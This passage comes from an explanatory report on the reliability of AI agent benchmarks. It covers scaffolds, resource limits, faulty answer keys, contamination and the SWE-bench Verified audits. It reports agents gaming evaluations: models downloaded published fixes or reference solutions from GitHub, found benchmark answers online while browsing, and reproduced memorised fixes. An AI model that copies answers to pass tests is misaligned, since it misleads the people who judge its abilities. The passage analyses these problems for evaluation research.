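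| Environment | Example | What drifts over time | What may survive a reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mocked interface: short functions that imitate a service | The shop tools and database in τ-bench | The real service changes, but the imitation doesn't | Very little, if the software reloads the whole database |
| Simulated website | WebArena | Live sites get new layouts and features, but the copy doesn't | Orders, posts and settings from earlier attempts, unless the evaluator restores each site's data |
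| Container with real software | SWE-Bench Pro V2 | Packages and online services that the task needs from outside | Altered programs and stored downloads, if anyone reuses the container |
| Live web | Online Mind2Web, with 300 tasks on 136 sites | Pages, prices and search results | Anything the agent has bought, sent or posted |

A container with network access isn't fully isolated. In Liu and Han's early runs, DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the published fix from GitHub, the site that hosts the projects' code, in 71% of attempts. Dan and colleagues found that one strong model had copied reference solutions from GitHub in 351 of the tasks it solved. When they blocked the site, it solved only 237 of those tasks. Both teams now allow network access only to the model itself. This makes the scores easier to interpret but the work less realistic, since programmers normally look things up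 online. Liu and Han also dropped eight of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified because checking the answers requires a public web service.

A task that uses the live web can become harder or easier without anyone changing it. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from AssistantBench, a set of questions that agents answer by browsing. One question asks for the smallest house with at least two bedrooms and two bathrooms sold in Prince Edward Island between June 2022 and May 2024. An agent found a promising house, but the listings were dated May 2025, and the sites' defences against bots blocked it from the property records. In eight cases, the task became easier because agents found the benchmark's own answer online while browsing.

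### How much the scaffold changes the score

Scaffolds, which many papers call harnesses, differ in how much text they give the model at each step. Mini-SWE-agent keeps the whole history of an attempt until it no longer fits in the model's *context window*, the most text the model can process at once. Anthropic's Claude Code adds tools for searching and editing files, and shortens the history when it gets long. Claude Code's instructions and tool descriptions take up 16,600 tokens at every step, compared with 800 for mini-SWE-agent.

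In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue that on long tasks, the choice of scaffold often matters more than the choice between similarly strong models. They conclude that nobody should use agents' scores to compare models unless the scaffolds are public. Their evidence includes a difference of "nearly 48 percentage points" between scores for the same model, o4-mini, on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard.

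Kapoor and colleagues built this leaderboard from 21,730 attempts by nine models on nine benchmarks, at a cost of about $40,000. On 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, they compared SWE-Agent, a scaffold designed to repair code, with a generalist scaffold that they also used on other benchmarks.

| Model | SWE-Agent | Generalist scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, low reasoning effort | 54% | 6% |
| o4-mini, high reasoning effort | 50% | 2% |
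| o3 | 46% | 0% |
| GPT-5 | 46% | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 54% | 42% |

The figure is correct, and the gap is exactly 48 points at both levels of reasoning effort. Each score comes from a single run, so the smaller gaps are uncertain. The leaderboard's page for this test, *SWE-bench Verified Mini*, now includes two runs of the same agent with Claude Opus 4.1 that are 14 points apart, but chance can't plausibly explain a gap of 48 points.

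The original results don't support Zhang and colleagues' further claim that such gaps are much larger than the spread between models under either scaffold. Scores ranged from 0% to 54% with SWE-Agent and from 0% to 46% with the generalist scaffold. For SWE-Agent, the claim holds only if the three weakest models are excluded, which narrows the range to 44–54%.

The o4-mini result is also unusual. With the generalist scaffold, no OpenAI model scored above 12% on these tasks, while the Claude models scored between 24% and 46%. But on GAIA, a test of web research, o4-mini at low effort scored 58.2% with the generalist scaffold and 47.9% with a specialised one. Something evidently went wrong when OpenAI's models used the generalist scaffold to repair code, but the scores don't show what. The 48-point difference is better evidence that a scaffold can fail badly with particular models than of how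 much the choice of scaffold usually affects scores.

Zhang and colleagues' own experiment is better controlled. They ran GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1 twice on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified with each of three scaffolds. The fullest scaffold included retries and checks and shortened the history, while the simplest did none of these. Moving from the simplest to the fullest raised scores by 8.5 to 13 points, but models with the same scaffold were only 2.5 to 5 points apart. The design favours this result, because they chose models with similar scores on a public leaderboard and built the scaffolds to differ. They also report that the ranking of two models often reversed between scaffolds, but several of these reversals depend on a lead of half a point, or one attempt out of 200.

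Results differ less between finished scaffold products. Liu and Han ran seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, and repeated some runs to measure how much results varied without any change. On 45 hard tasks, switching scaffolds changed the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, the same as rerunning one scaffold, while switching models changed 26%. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 36 or 37 tasks in Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode.

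There were exceptions. On a larger set of 445 tasks, Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two scaffolds. A likely cause is that OpenCode doesn't let a model continue a reply that has reached the length limit. This ended 34 attempts, 33 of which failed. But on the hard tasks, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 14 points higher in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent.

Other evidence suggests that elaborate scaffolds add little for strong models. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) tested four models on 58 sequences of coding requests. Each model's pass rate was at least as high with mini-SWE-agent, a simple scaffold, as with three other scaffolds. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) lists Claude Opus 5 at 97% with mini-SWE-agent, which leaves little room for a more elaborate scaffold to improve the score on that benchmark.

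The scaffold matters more when the model's context window is small. In *Same Model, Different Harness*, Lewis (2026) limited a model to a context window of 20,480 tokens. The model completely solved 43 of 169 tasks with the full history in its prompt. It completely solved 72 when the scaffold shortened old tool results and responded to repeated or stalled work.

Scaffolds can also change the cost of running an agent far more than its score. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) tested two models in three scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks. Pass rates for the same model differed by at most 8 points, but one scaffold, OpenCode, used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as another, Goose. Some of that difference may come from how the two count tokens. Liu and Han calculated costs from token counts and list prices, and found differences between scaffolds ranging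 from under 10% to about fourfold, depending on the model.

### One scaffold for every model, or the best for each?

SWE-bench's maintainers run every model in the same scaffold, mini-SWE-agent, for one of their leaderboards, so that differences in score come from the models. But a shared scaffold can suit some models better than others. Liu and Han cite research in which models trained on transcripts from one scaffold lost up to 29 points when run in another. Epoch AI says that measuring the best performance agents can achieve requires using leading products like Claude Code, although this makes results harder to reproduce.

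The choice of scaffold can determine which model scores higher. Kapoor and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 on Online Mind2Web with two scaffolds, Browser-Use and SeeAct, and the four scores support different conclusions depending on which ones are compared.

| Comparison | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5 | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both in Browser-Use | 40.0% | 32.0% | Which model is better for someone who uses Browser-Use? |
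| Both in SeeAct | 36.7% | 42.3% | Which is better for someone who uses SeeAct? |
| Each in its better scaffold | 40.0% | 42.3% | Which complete agent is best? |
| Average over both scaffolds | 38.4% | 37.2% | Which model does better across scaffolds? |

Each score comes from one run of 300 tasks, so only the 8-point gap in Browser-Use is likely to be more than chance. Live websites may also have changed between runs, and picking each model's higher score favours the luckier run.

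A buyer can ignore the underlying model and compare complete agents. Researchers who want to rank the models themselves need results from several scaffolds, and adding more tasks won't replace them. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, show why with a measure of how reliably a test ranks models, from 0 to 1:

R = V_M / (V_M + V_MT/n + V_MS/s + V_E/(ns))

Here n is the number of tasks and s is the number of scaffolds. V_M is the variance between models that persists across tasks and scaffolds. V_MT measures how much the models' relative performance changes from task to task, V_MS measures how much it changes from scaffold to scaffold, and V_E is the remaining variation. Adding tasks shrinks every unwanted term except V_MS/s. If V_M is 4 and V_MS is 2, the reliability of a test with one scaffold can't exceed 4/6, or about 0.67, even with infinitely many tasks.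 Using two scaffolds raises that limit to 4/5, or 0.80.

Using data from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard and a second collection of benchmarks, Hardy and colleagues estimated a reliability of 0.94 to 0.99 for ranking complete agents, but only 0.15 to 0.84 for ranking models. Adding more similar tasks, no matter how many, would raise the reliability for models by at most about 0.10. The estimates for models are rough because the leaderboard has only two or three scaffolds per benchmark. They also include the generalist scaffold's strange results with OpenAI's models.

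### Memory, processing power and time

Anthropic found the 6-point effect on Terminal-Bench 2.0 by comparing six setups. The strictest gave each container exactly the memory and processing power that the benchmark recommends, and the most generous had no limit. Container software has separate settings for how much memory a container is guaranteed and how much it can use before being shut down. In the strictest setup these were equal, so a momentary peak in memory use could end an attempt.

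Raising the resource limit to three times the recommended amount cut infrastructure failures from 5.8% to 2.1%. The success rate didn't change significantly, because most of the agents that had crashed would have failed anyway. Removing the limit altogether cut infrastructure failures by only another 1.6 points, but the success rate rose by almost 4 points, as methods that need a lot of memory began to work. On one statistics task, a tight limit stops models that start by installing data-science packages, but not those that write the calculations themselves.

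Anthropic also varied memory alone on 227 SWE-bench tasks, with ten attempts at each. Scores were only 1.54 points higher with five times the baseline memory, probably because these tasks need less memory. Neither experiment isolates the effect of processing power. Anthropic recommends that benchmarks specify both the guaranteed amount and the shutdown limit, and set them so that scores at the two levels differ only by chance.

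Liu and Han tested time limits on a small scale. With Qwen3.8-27B in OpenCode, nine of 45 attempts ran out of time after 96 minutes, and six of those failed. Raising the limit to ten hours eliminated the timeouts but changed the number of passes by only one. Shorter limits may matter more. Vats and Golev allowed 15 minutes and classified three to ten of every 50 attempts as failures due to time, but they didn't test whether more time would have helped.

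### Four coding scores from one week

In September 2026, Meta released Muse Spark 1.3 with a score of 75.4% on DeepSWE, a coding benchmark. In the same week, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra (74.1%), Google released Gemini 3.8 Flash (73.7%) and Anthropic released Fable 5.1 (67.4%). *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* (Marie, 2026) found that these scores didn't come from a single controlled comparison, so they don't establish that Meta's model is the best at coding. Meta ran its own model and took its competitors' scores from a public leaderboard. The companies disclosed only part of their setups, some of which differed substantially.

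Marie also found two scores for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 on AutomationBench, another test of agents. Anthropic reported 26.9%, while Meta reported 50.3%. The benchmark version, scaffold, tools, limits and scoring could each have contributed to the difference. If setups can nearly double one model's score, Muse Spark's lead of 1.3 points over GPT-6 Astra could easily come from its setup.

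## Test items: sources, errors and leakage into training data

Giving every model the same scaffold, limits and scorer doesn't help much if the items are faulty or the answers were in the models' training data. The shop needs fifty items for its benchmark. It can copy questions from an exam for customer-service staff, pay experienced employees to write new ones, pick real requests out of its chat logs or have a language model generate them. Builders of coding benchmarks can also collect old bug reports from public software projects, along with the programmers' fixes.

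| Source | Realism | Cost | Quality of the answers | Exposure to training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing exams | Low for most jobs, since exam questions are neater than real problems | Low | Usually good, because examiners have checked them | High, since questions and answers circulate online |
| Expert writing | Depends on what the experts have to write | High | Good if a second expert checks them | Low until someone publishes the items |
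| Logged user requests | High | Moderate, mainly for removing personal details and settling the answers | Poor at first, because a log shows what an employee did, which may have been wrong | Low if the company keeps its logs private |
| Harvested software issues | High, since the bugs are real | Low to collect, high to check | Mixed, because the tests that came with a fix may demand more than the bug report does | High, since the fix is public |
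| Generation by models | Often low | Low | Uncertain, unless a program can calculate the answer | Low at first, though a model may reproduce items it has seen |

Most benchmark makers combine sources. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks from six leading conferences, with the help of 29 experts, to study *construct validity*, meaning whether a test measures what its makers say it measures. Makers wrote at least some items by hand for 43.3% of the benchmarks, reused items from earlier benchmarks for 42.6%, and generated some with a language model for 31.2%. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Reusing items saves work, but it carries over the older benchmark's errors and makes it more likely that the items are in models' training data.

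### Which tasks a score represents

The items in a benchmark are a sample from a larger set of possible tasks, called the *population*. If the shop picks fifty requests at random from last month's chats, the agent's score estimates how it would have done on all of them. If employees pick fifty requests they remember, the sample probably contains too many from strange or angry customers, and it's unclear what population it represents.

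Bean and colleagues found that only 17.1% of the benchmarks drew any of their items at random. They also found that 12.3% used only data that were easy to get, and 27.0% used some. One of their examples of such data is AIME, a maths exam that students sit without calculators. The exam's writers choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a high score on AIME questions doesn't predict how a model will do on similar problems with larger numbers.

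SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real bug reports, but they cover a narrow range. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025), a review for Epoch AI, found that nearly half come from a single project, the web framework Django, and over 80% come from five of the twelve projects. Half the reports date from 2020 or earlier. Annotators judged that an experienced engineer could fix about 90% of the bugs in under an hour. The builders kept only fixes that came with new tests and then removed unclear reports, which favours small bugs. A score of 80% therefore reflects success on small, clearly described fixes in famous Python projects, and is weak evidence that a model can design a new feature in a company's private code.

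### Wrong keys and hidden requirements

Even a well-chosen sample can contain questions with wrong answers in the answer key. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) audited samples from fifteen older benchmarks. They gave each question to several leading models and inspected by hand every question that any model got wrong.

In a sample of 300 questions from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, Vendrow and colleagues removed 26 as badly written and corrected the answer to one more. Those 27 questions are 9% of the sample, although their text puts the error rate at 5%. One question gives the number of bags of cookies as 14 and then asks how many bags there are, but the answer key has 2. Another describes ten stalls of cows and, a sentence later, twenty. They also removed or corrected 30 of 200 questions from TabFact, a test of reading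 tables. These counts are minimums, because the method misses any faulty question on which every model's answer matches the key.

An error rate of 5% matters little when models score 40% and 60%, but a lot when they score near 95%. Let *e* be the share of faulty items, *a* the model's accuracy on the sound ones, and *m* how often its answer matches a faulty key. Its score is then

S = (1 − e)a + em

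Suppose 5% of a test's keys are wrong. Model A is right on 99% of the sound items and Model B on 97%. If neither ever matches a wrong key, they score 94.05% and 92.15%. B makes three times as many real mistakes as A, but the test marks only 1.3 times as many of its answers wrong. If B sometimes gives the same wrong answer as the key, the order can change:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on sound items | 99% | 97% |
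| Agreement with the faulty keys | 0% | 40% |
| Reported score | 94.05% | 94.15% |

If 5% of a test's answer keys are wrong, a model that leads another by one percentage point on the items with correct keys will only tie with it overall if it matches the wrong keys 19 percentage points less often. A score above 95% is also a warning sign, because a model can reach it only by matching some of the wrong keys.

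A model might match a faulty key because it made the same mistake as the item's writer, read an ambiguous question in the same way or saw the key in training. In GSM8K, TabFact and two other benchmarks, Vendrow and colleagues found that the share of faulty questions was higher than the error rates reported for leading models, so the models must have matched the key on some faulty questions. The faulty questions also hid real failures. On most of the benchmarks, no model answered every question correctly after the clean-up.

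In coding tasks, the usual problem is a *hidden requirement*, something the scorer checks for but the task description leaves out. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from the original SWE-bench, in which a user reports that a library ignores a setting called "copy". The tests pass only if the agent's code issues a warning with the exact wording that the project's programmers chose in a discussion the agent can't see. A hidden requirement hurts the agent's score as much as a wrong answer key does, and so does a scorer that rejects correct answers because of their format.

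### What counts as contamination

*Contamination* is the presence of test items or their answers in a model's training data. It can happen without cheating, because developers train models on huge amounts of web text and test items get into that text by several routes. *Infini-gram mini* (2025), a tool for searching web-scale text, found four. Some benchmarks, such as SWE-bench, come from the web. Other benchmarks and online quizzes copy test items, including some from GSM8K. Papers and blogs quote items as examples, and some items coincide with text that was already online. Most of the contaminated entries contained both the question and the answer.

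Two other practices can raise a score in similar ways. One is *tuning on similar tasks*. A developer might train a model on a million school maths problems, none of them from GSM8K. The model gets better at school maths, but its GSM8K score becomes a worse guide to how well it reasons about anything else.

The other is *repeated selection on a public test*. Suppose a developer tries 20 equally good versions of a model and releases the one with the best score. If each score has an independent random error of about three points, the winner's score will be five to six points too high on average, even though no version was trained on a test item. Bean and colleagues describe the same effect across a field, where researchers keep the methods that do well on a popular benchmark, and say it effectively contaminates the test. Keeping the terms separate is still useful because filtering the training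 data prevents contamination but doesn't prevent selection.

### How evaluators look for it

A developer can search its own training data for test items. Outsiders usually can't verify whether a model trained on a particular item, as *LogitTrace* (2025) points out, so they have to rely on indirect evidence.

Evaluators can write *parallel items*, new questions that match the old ones in style and difficulty. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* introduced GSM1k, a parallel set for GSM8K, matched on measures such as the share of people who could solve the problems and the number of steps in the solutions. Accuracy fell by up to 8% on the new problems. Several model families did worse at almost every size, but many of the leading models showed little or no drop.

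Models that gave the original GSM8K text a higher probability tended to lose more accuracy on GSM1k, but this accounted for only about a third of the variation (r² = 0.36), so memorised text probably isn't the only cause. Repeated selection based on GSM8K scores would also produce a drop, as would new problems that are slightly harder despite the matching. Tuning on similar tasks would not produce one, because the new problems are of the same kind. Parallel items also take a lot of work to write and check. Scale Labs needed three weeks, a team of teachers and other specialists, and three rounds of checking to build GSM1k.

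*Comparison by date* takes fewer resources. Evaluators compare a model's results on tasks from before and after its training data ends, since it can't have trained on tasks that didn't exist yet. But tasks from different periods may differ in difficulty. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.4-mini solved 46.8% of SWE-bench Verified but only 17.3% of 110 tasks created after its release. Some of that gap could come from exposure and some from harder tasks. If the newer tasks are easier, the comparison can instead hide the effect of exposure. Brand and Denain mention a related benchmark on which a model did better on the newer tasks, possibly for this reason.

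*Verbatim recall* tests check directly for memorised text. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) gave models the first part of a maths problem, such as the first 60%, and checked whether they could complete the wording and answer correctly. A model that answers a question correctly without seeing all of it was probably trained on it.

Failing to recall a test question proves much less than recalling it, because a model may have trained on a question it doesn't recite. *KMMMU* (2026), a Korean exam benchmark, gave three leading models the first 35% of each question, and they mostly didn't try to continue it faithfully. The paper reports no strong evidence of simple memorisation. *When Large Language Models Know the Table* (2025) ran four recall tests on famous public datasets, including one about Titanic passengers, and the models reproduced almost nothing. These datasets circulate so widely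 that the tests probably missed the models' exposure to them.

Successful recall is also hard to interpret without a comparison. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites a study in which models named the right file to edit up to 76% of the time for SWE-bench tasks and up to 53% of the time in projects outside the benchmark. Much of the 76% may therefore be good guessing rather than memorisation.

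### SWE-bench Verified, from release to withdrawal

The original SWE-bench appeared in October 2023 with 2,294 tasks. Some of its hidden tests fail until the bug is fixed, and others check that everything else still works. OpenAI wanted to use the benchmark to track how well its models could act autonomously, as part of its framework for assessing dangerous capabilities. But it found that many tasks were unclear, had unfair tests or ran unreliably, and it worried that these problems made scores too low.

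OpenAI hired 93 software developers to check 1,699 of the tasks. Three developers rated each task from 0 to 3 for how unclear the report was and how likely the tests were to reject valid solutions. OpenAI removed a task if even one rating was 2 or higher. By this standard, 38.3% of the tasks had reports that were too vague and 61.1% had tests that might be unfair. In total, OpenAI removed 68.3% of the tasks.

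From the remaining tasks, OpenAI and the SWE-bench team chose 500 for SWE-bench Verified, which they released on 13 August 2024. GPT-4o's best score with a public scaffold rose from 16% on the original SWE-bench to 33.2% on the new set. The new set contained more easy tasks, but OpenAI also found higher scores among tasks of similar difficulty, which is consistent with having removed impossible tasks and not just hard ones. When it released the set, OpenAI warned that models trained on internet text had probably already seen the tasks.

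Companies soon quoted scores on the benchmark whenever they released a model. In June 2025, Brand and Denain estimated that only 5% to 10% of the tasks were faulty. They had examined 40 of the 85 tasks that none of the five best agents could solve and judged 14 of those 40 invalid.

On 23 February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, and recommended that other developers do the same. The best published score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were limiting further gains.

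OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5% of the 138 tasks, the tests were too narrow and required details that a correct solution didn't need. For example, one set of tests required a function named "get_annotation", a name that doesn't appear in the bug report. In another 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked for things outside the report. One report described a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests came from a fix for three faults. The other 5.1% had different problems.

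The 59.4% is a share of the 138 tasks that the engineers reviewed. It amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the full 500, which is still well above Brand and Denain's estimate. The 362 tasks that the engineers didn't review may contain more faults.

OpenAI's other reason was contamination. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a setting called "edit_only" that the bug report didn't specify, and the model's reasoning included the fact that Django had added it around version 4.1. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models about every task for up to 15 turns, changing its approach between turns. All three could reproduce some of the material. Given only a task's ID, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of the bug report and the exact code change. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the original code word for word, and GPT-5.2 produced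 the exact fix from a short hint.

These examples leave little doubt that the models had seen some of the solutions. They don't show how much this raised the models' scores, because OpenAI didn't report how many tasks each model could recall or how well it did on the others. GPT-5 also had access to the correct fix while asking the questions, so it could have given hints, though OpenAI used a second model to check for this. Some of the knowledge may have come from Django's release notes, which a programmer could also read. The Decoder, a technology news site, adds that OpenAI may have had a strategic interest in retiring a benchmark that could make its rivals look better than they are, although OpenAI's own model was among the three.

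Later scores make the 16% hard to interpret. Claude Opus 5 passed 97% of the 500 tasks, or 485, on Vals AI's leaderboard. Even if it passed all 418 tasks without a known fault, it must also have passed at least 67 of the 82 that OpenAI considered extremely difficult or impossible. It may have memorised the answers or guessed the hidden requirements from the surrounding code. The faults may also have been less serious than the engineers thought, and the benchmark's maintainers have repaired some tasks.

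### Later audits

A March 2026 audit by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, found that tests also accept faulty patches. Four maintainers of three of the projects reviewed 296 patches written by AI agents, without knowing who or what had written them. They would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests. Some of the rejected patches had poor style, but others broke other code or didn't fix the bug.

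The maintainers accepted only 68% of the original human fixes. After METR adjusted for this, the acceptance rate for the agents' fixes was still about 24 percentage points below the automatic score. The agents had no chance to respond to criticism, as a programmer normally would. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5.

METR also had maintainers review 31 patches, for 27 bugs, that had failed the tests. The tests had wrongly rejected a valid patch for only one bug. In OpenAI's audit, engineers judged whether the tests on the hardest tasks could reject some correct solution, while METR's reviewers judged whether particular failed patches were correct. The two results can both be right, despite seeming to conflict, if agents usually fail those tasks for other reasons as well.

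Epoch AI now labels SWE-bench Verified "Flawed" on its results page. The page also shows that companies used the benchmark inconsistently. OpenAI ran GPT-5 on 477 tasks and Anthropic ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489, while Epoch AI uses 484. Epoch AI also deletes the later part of each project's version history so that agents can't copy the human fix.

The replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, also had many broken tasks. Its public part has 731 tasks in several programming languages. OpenAI had recommended it, and the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) moved its dashboard to it, as CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* explains. The best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Then OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported that about 30% of the tasks were broken and retracted the recommendation. Human reviewers had found 34.1% of the tasks broken, and a review led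 by AI agents had found 27.4%. According to OpenAI, programmers write bug reports and tests for colleagues who can ask questions, so the two often don't fit together as a self-contained task.

*Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) dates this audit to July 2026 and criticises OpenAI for not publishing which tasks it judged faulty in either benchmark. OpenAI had released all its annotations in 2024. Without the newer labels, nobody else can check its judgements or recalculate old scores using only the sound tasks.

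### Private, renewed and generated items

One remedy is to keep the items private. OpenAI now favours tests like its own GDPval, for which experts write tasks privately and trained reviewers grade the results, though it admits that this takes a lot of resources. Outsiders also can't check private items, and outside checks exposed many of the errors described above. Ganhotra points to OpenAI's internal test Expert-SWE, on which GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% and GPT-5.4 68.5%. OpenAI disclosed nothing about what the test contains or how anyone checked it, so readers can't tell what the improvement means.

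Ganhotra proposes that every published score come with a record of what reviewers checked and removed, any unstated requirements in the tests, and the model's score on any cleaner subset. An independent body could also keep the items private and inspect them. But running a private test on a company's model usually means sending the company the questions, so the evaluator has to trust it not to keep them. For public benchmarks, Bean and colleagues recommend holding back some items and adding a *canary string*, a unique piece of text that helps developers find the benchmark and remove it from training data. The string helps only if developers look for it and people who copy the items copy it too.

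*Renewed* benchmarks replace their items regularly. Chen and colleagues tested GPT-5.4-mini on 110 recent tasks from one such benchmark, SWE-rebench. New tasks solve the exposure problem for a while, and anyone can inspect them. But scores from March and September come from different tests, so a lower score in September could mean a worse model or a harder batch. Evaluators can run older models again on each new batch, but this costs money and is possible only while those models remain available. Small batches also give imprecise scores. With 110 tasks, a score of 17% has a standard error of almost four percentage points. Frequent renewal leaves less time to check the tasks, and new bug reports can have hidden requirements just as old ones do.

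*Generated variants* change the surface of an item but keep the underlying problem. Chen and colleagues made them for SWE-bench Verified by rewording the bug report, renaming the project's files and functions (Django's "QuerySet" might become "LedgerSuite"), reordering the code, and rewriting parts of it without changing what it does. The software translated the agent's commands back into the original names, so the same tests could score the result.

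| Model | Original tasks | All four changes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (on the 300 tasks with the most signs of recall) | 56.7% | 42.3% |

In the three models tested on each change separately, renaming had the largest effect, lowering scores by 6.0 to 7.4 points. Rewording the bug report made almost no difference. In one Django task, the agent submitted the same fix for both versions but needed 217 actions instead of 37.

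New names could also make the code harder for anyone to understand, since "LedgerSuite" suggests accounting. To check this, Chen and colleagues applied the same changes to the 110 recent tasks. GPT-5.4-mini solved 19 of them (17.3%) with or without the changes. This is weak evidence by itself, because a drop proportional to the one on SWE-bench Verified would have been only four or five tasks. The number of actions the model took is more convincing. It rose by 76% on the old tasks and only 8% on the new ones, so the model had evidently relied on familiar names in the old projects.

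The drop of 6 to 14 points measures the combined benefit of knowing the project and knowing the fix. A programmer who knows Django well would also be slower if someone renamed everything in it, even without having seen the fix. Chen and colleagues also ran a recall test in which human experts revealed each bug report piece by piece. Every model showed signs of recall on more than 65% of the tasks, including cases where it only named the right file or function. Each model recalled details of the fix or the tests on at least 18% of the tasks.

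Variants take less work to create than new tasks, but someone has to check that they still pose the same problem. Chen and colleagues reran the projects' tests after changing the code and had people inspect 100 examples of each kind of change. If evaluators generate different variants, their scores become harder to compare unless they publish the settings they used to generate them. Variants don't fix faulty items, because they are still scored with the original tests.

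### Very small subsets

Writing, checking and running items is expensive, so some evaluators use only a few items from a large benchmark. Several methods are meant to find a small set that gives nearly the same result as the full benchmark. They usually pick the most representative items based on how earlier models answered all of them.

Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025), in *How Reliable Is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, used existing results from hundreds of models to test whether a subset of a benchmark puts pairs of models in the same order as the full benchmark. They chose the subset using some of the models and tested it on others. Their measure is the smallest difference in full-benchmark accuracy between two models at which the subset orders them correctly at least 80% of the time.

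With ten questions from MMLU, that difference was 20 points for a random sample, 12.5 for a method called tinyBenchmarks and 3 for the best method, Anchor Points. On the harder MMLU-Pro, no method could reliably order models less than 3.5 points apart with ten questions. With around 250 questions, the difference fell to 2 points or less and random sampling did about as well as the other methods, so an evaluator who can use that many questions might as well draw them at random.

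Small subsets are least reliable for comparing models with similar scores, which are the comparisons people usually care about. Among 32 models of the same size, 51% of the pairs were within five points of each other on MMLU-Pro, too close for any method to order reliably with 25 questions. Even with 1,000 questions, most methods couldn't reliably order the 21% of pairs within two points. Yauney and colleagues used multiple-choice questions and models that scored no more than 59% on MMLU-Pro, so the exact figures may not apply to current models or to agents.

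Evaluators most want to save money on agent benchmarks. *SWE-bench Verified Mini*, on which Kapoor and colleagues compared scaffolds, is a random 50 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. If 82 of the 500 are faulty, a random 50 will include about eight of them on average, but could easily include as few as three or as many as 13. A model's score on the small set could therefore differ from its score on the full set by several points just because of which faulty tasks the small set includes. Comparisons between models are affected less, because every model is tested on the same tasks.

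## Scoring by fixed rules

The simplest way to score responses is with fixed rules, which a program applies in the same way every time. They cost little to run, and anyone with the saved responses can repeat the scoring. But if a rule scores a certain kind of answer incorrectly, it will do so in every run, so repeating the test doesn't reveal the mistake.

The table uses the lamp refund to show how four common rules can fail in both directions.

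| Rule | Good response it can reject | Bad response it can accept |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the log-probabilities of the answer options | A model leans towards "declined" at first but would write "refund approved" after checking the dates | A model prefers "refund approved" only because the phrase is more common |
| Extract the written answer and match it to a key | "The refund is thirty-five dollars", if the rule looks for digits | "The refund is not $35", if the rule looks for "$35" anywhere |
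| Run unit tests on the model's code | A working refund function whose name differs from the one the tests call | A function that works on the tested orders but fails on discounted ones |
| Check the final state of the environment | A refund to a gift card, if the policy allows it but the key lists only the bank card | The right refund, issued without checking the customer's identity |

### Option probabilities and written answers

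Evaluators can score a multiple-choice question by comparing the probabilities of its options, or they can let the model write a reply and read off its choice. Let q be the question, a an option and r any reasoning the model might write first. The first method uses P(a | q), the probability that the model gives the answer immediately. With the second, the chance of getting a is

Σᵣ P(r | q) · P(a | q, r)

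which averages over everything the model might write on the way. A model could give "declined" a probability of 0.6 when it has to answer at once, but nearly always write "approved" after noting that twelve days is less than thirty.

The two methods can disagree even when the model doesn't reason. A common shortcut is to compare only the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D as the first token of the reply. Wang, Ma and colleagues found in *My Answer is C* (2024) that the most probable letter may differ from the one the model then chooses, partly because chat models start with words like "Sure" or refuse to answer. Telling the model to start with a letter didn't solve the problem. In *Look at the Text* (2024), Gemma-7B scored 30.2% on MMLU by first token and 50.8% by written answer, while Mistral-7B scored about 53% either way.

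The pattern persists beyond these old, small models. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026) audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks with ten models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Switching between log-probabilities and written answers changed the scores of eight models. The median change was 2.8 percentage points, and the largest was 40.9.

Comparing the full text of the options instead of their letters brings back the advantage of short answers. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2025) examined this on HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most plausible ending to a short text. It found that scores still correlated with length after the usual correction, which divides them by the number of bytes.

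*The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026) defends scoring by log-probabilities because it doesn't require extracting an answer from the model's text and doesn't depend on sampling settings. The method also suits models that haven't yet learned to follow instructions. The scores are repeatable, but they don't measure the written answers that users of a finished chatbot see.

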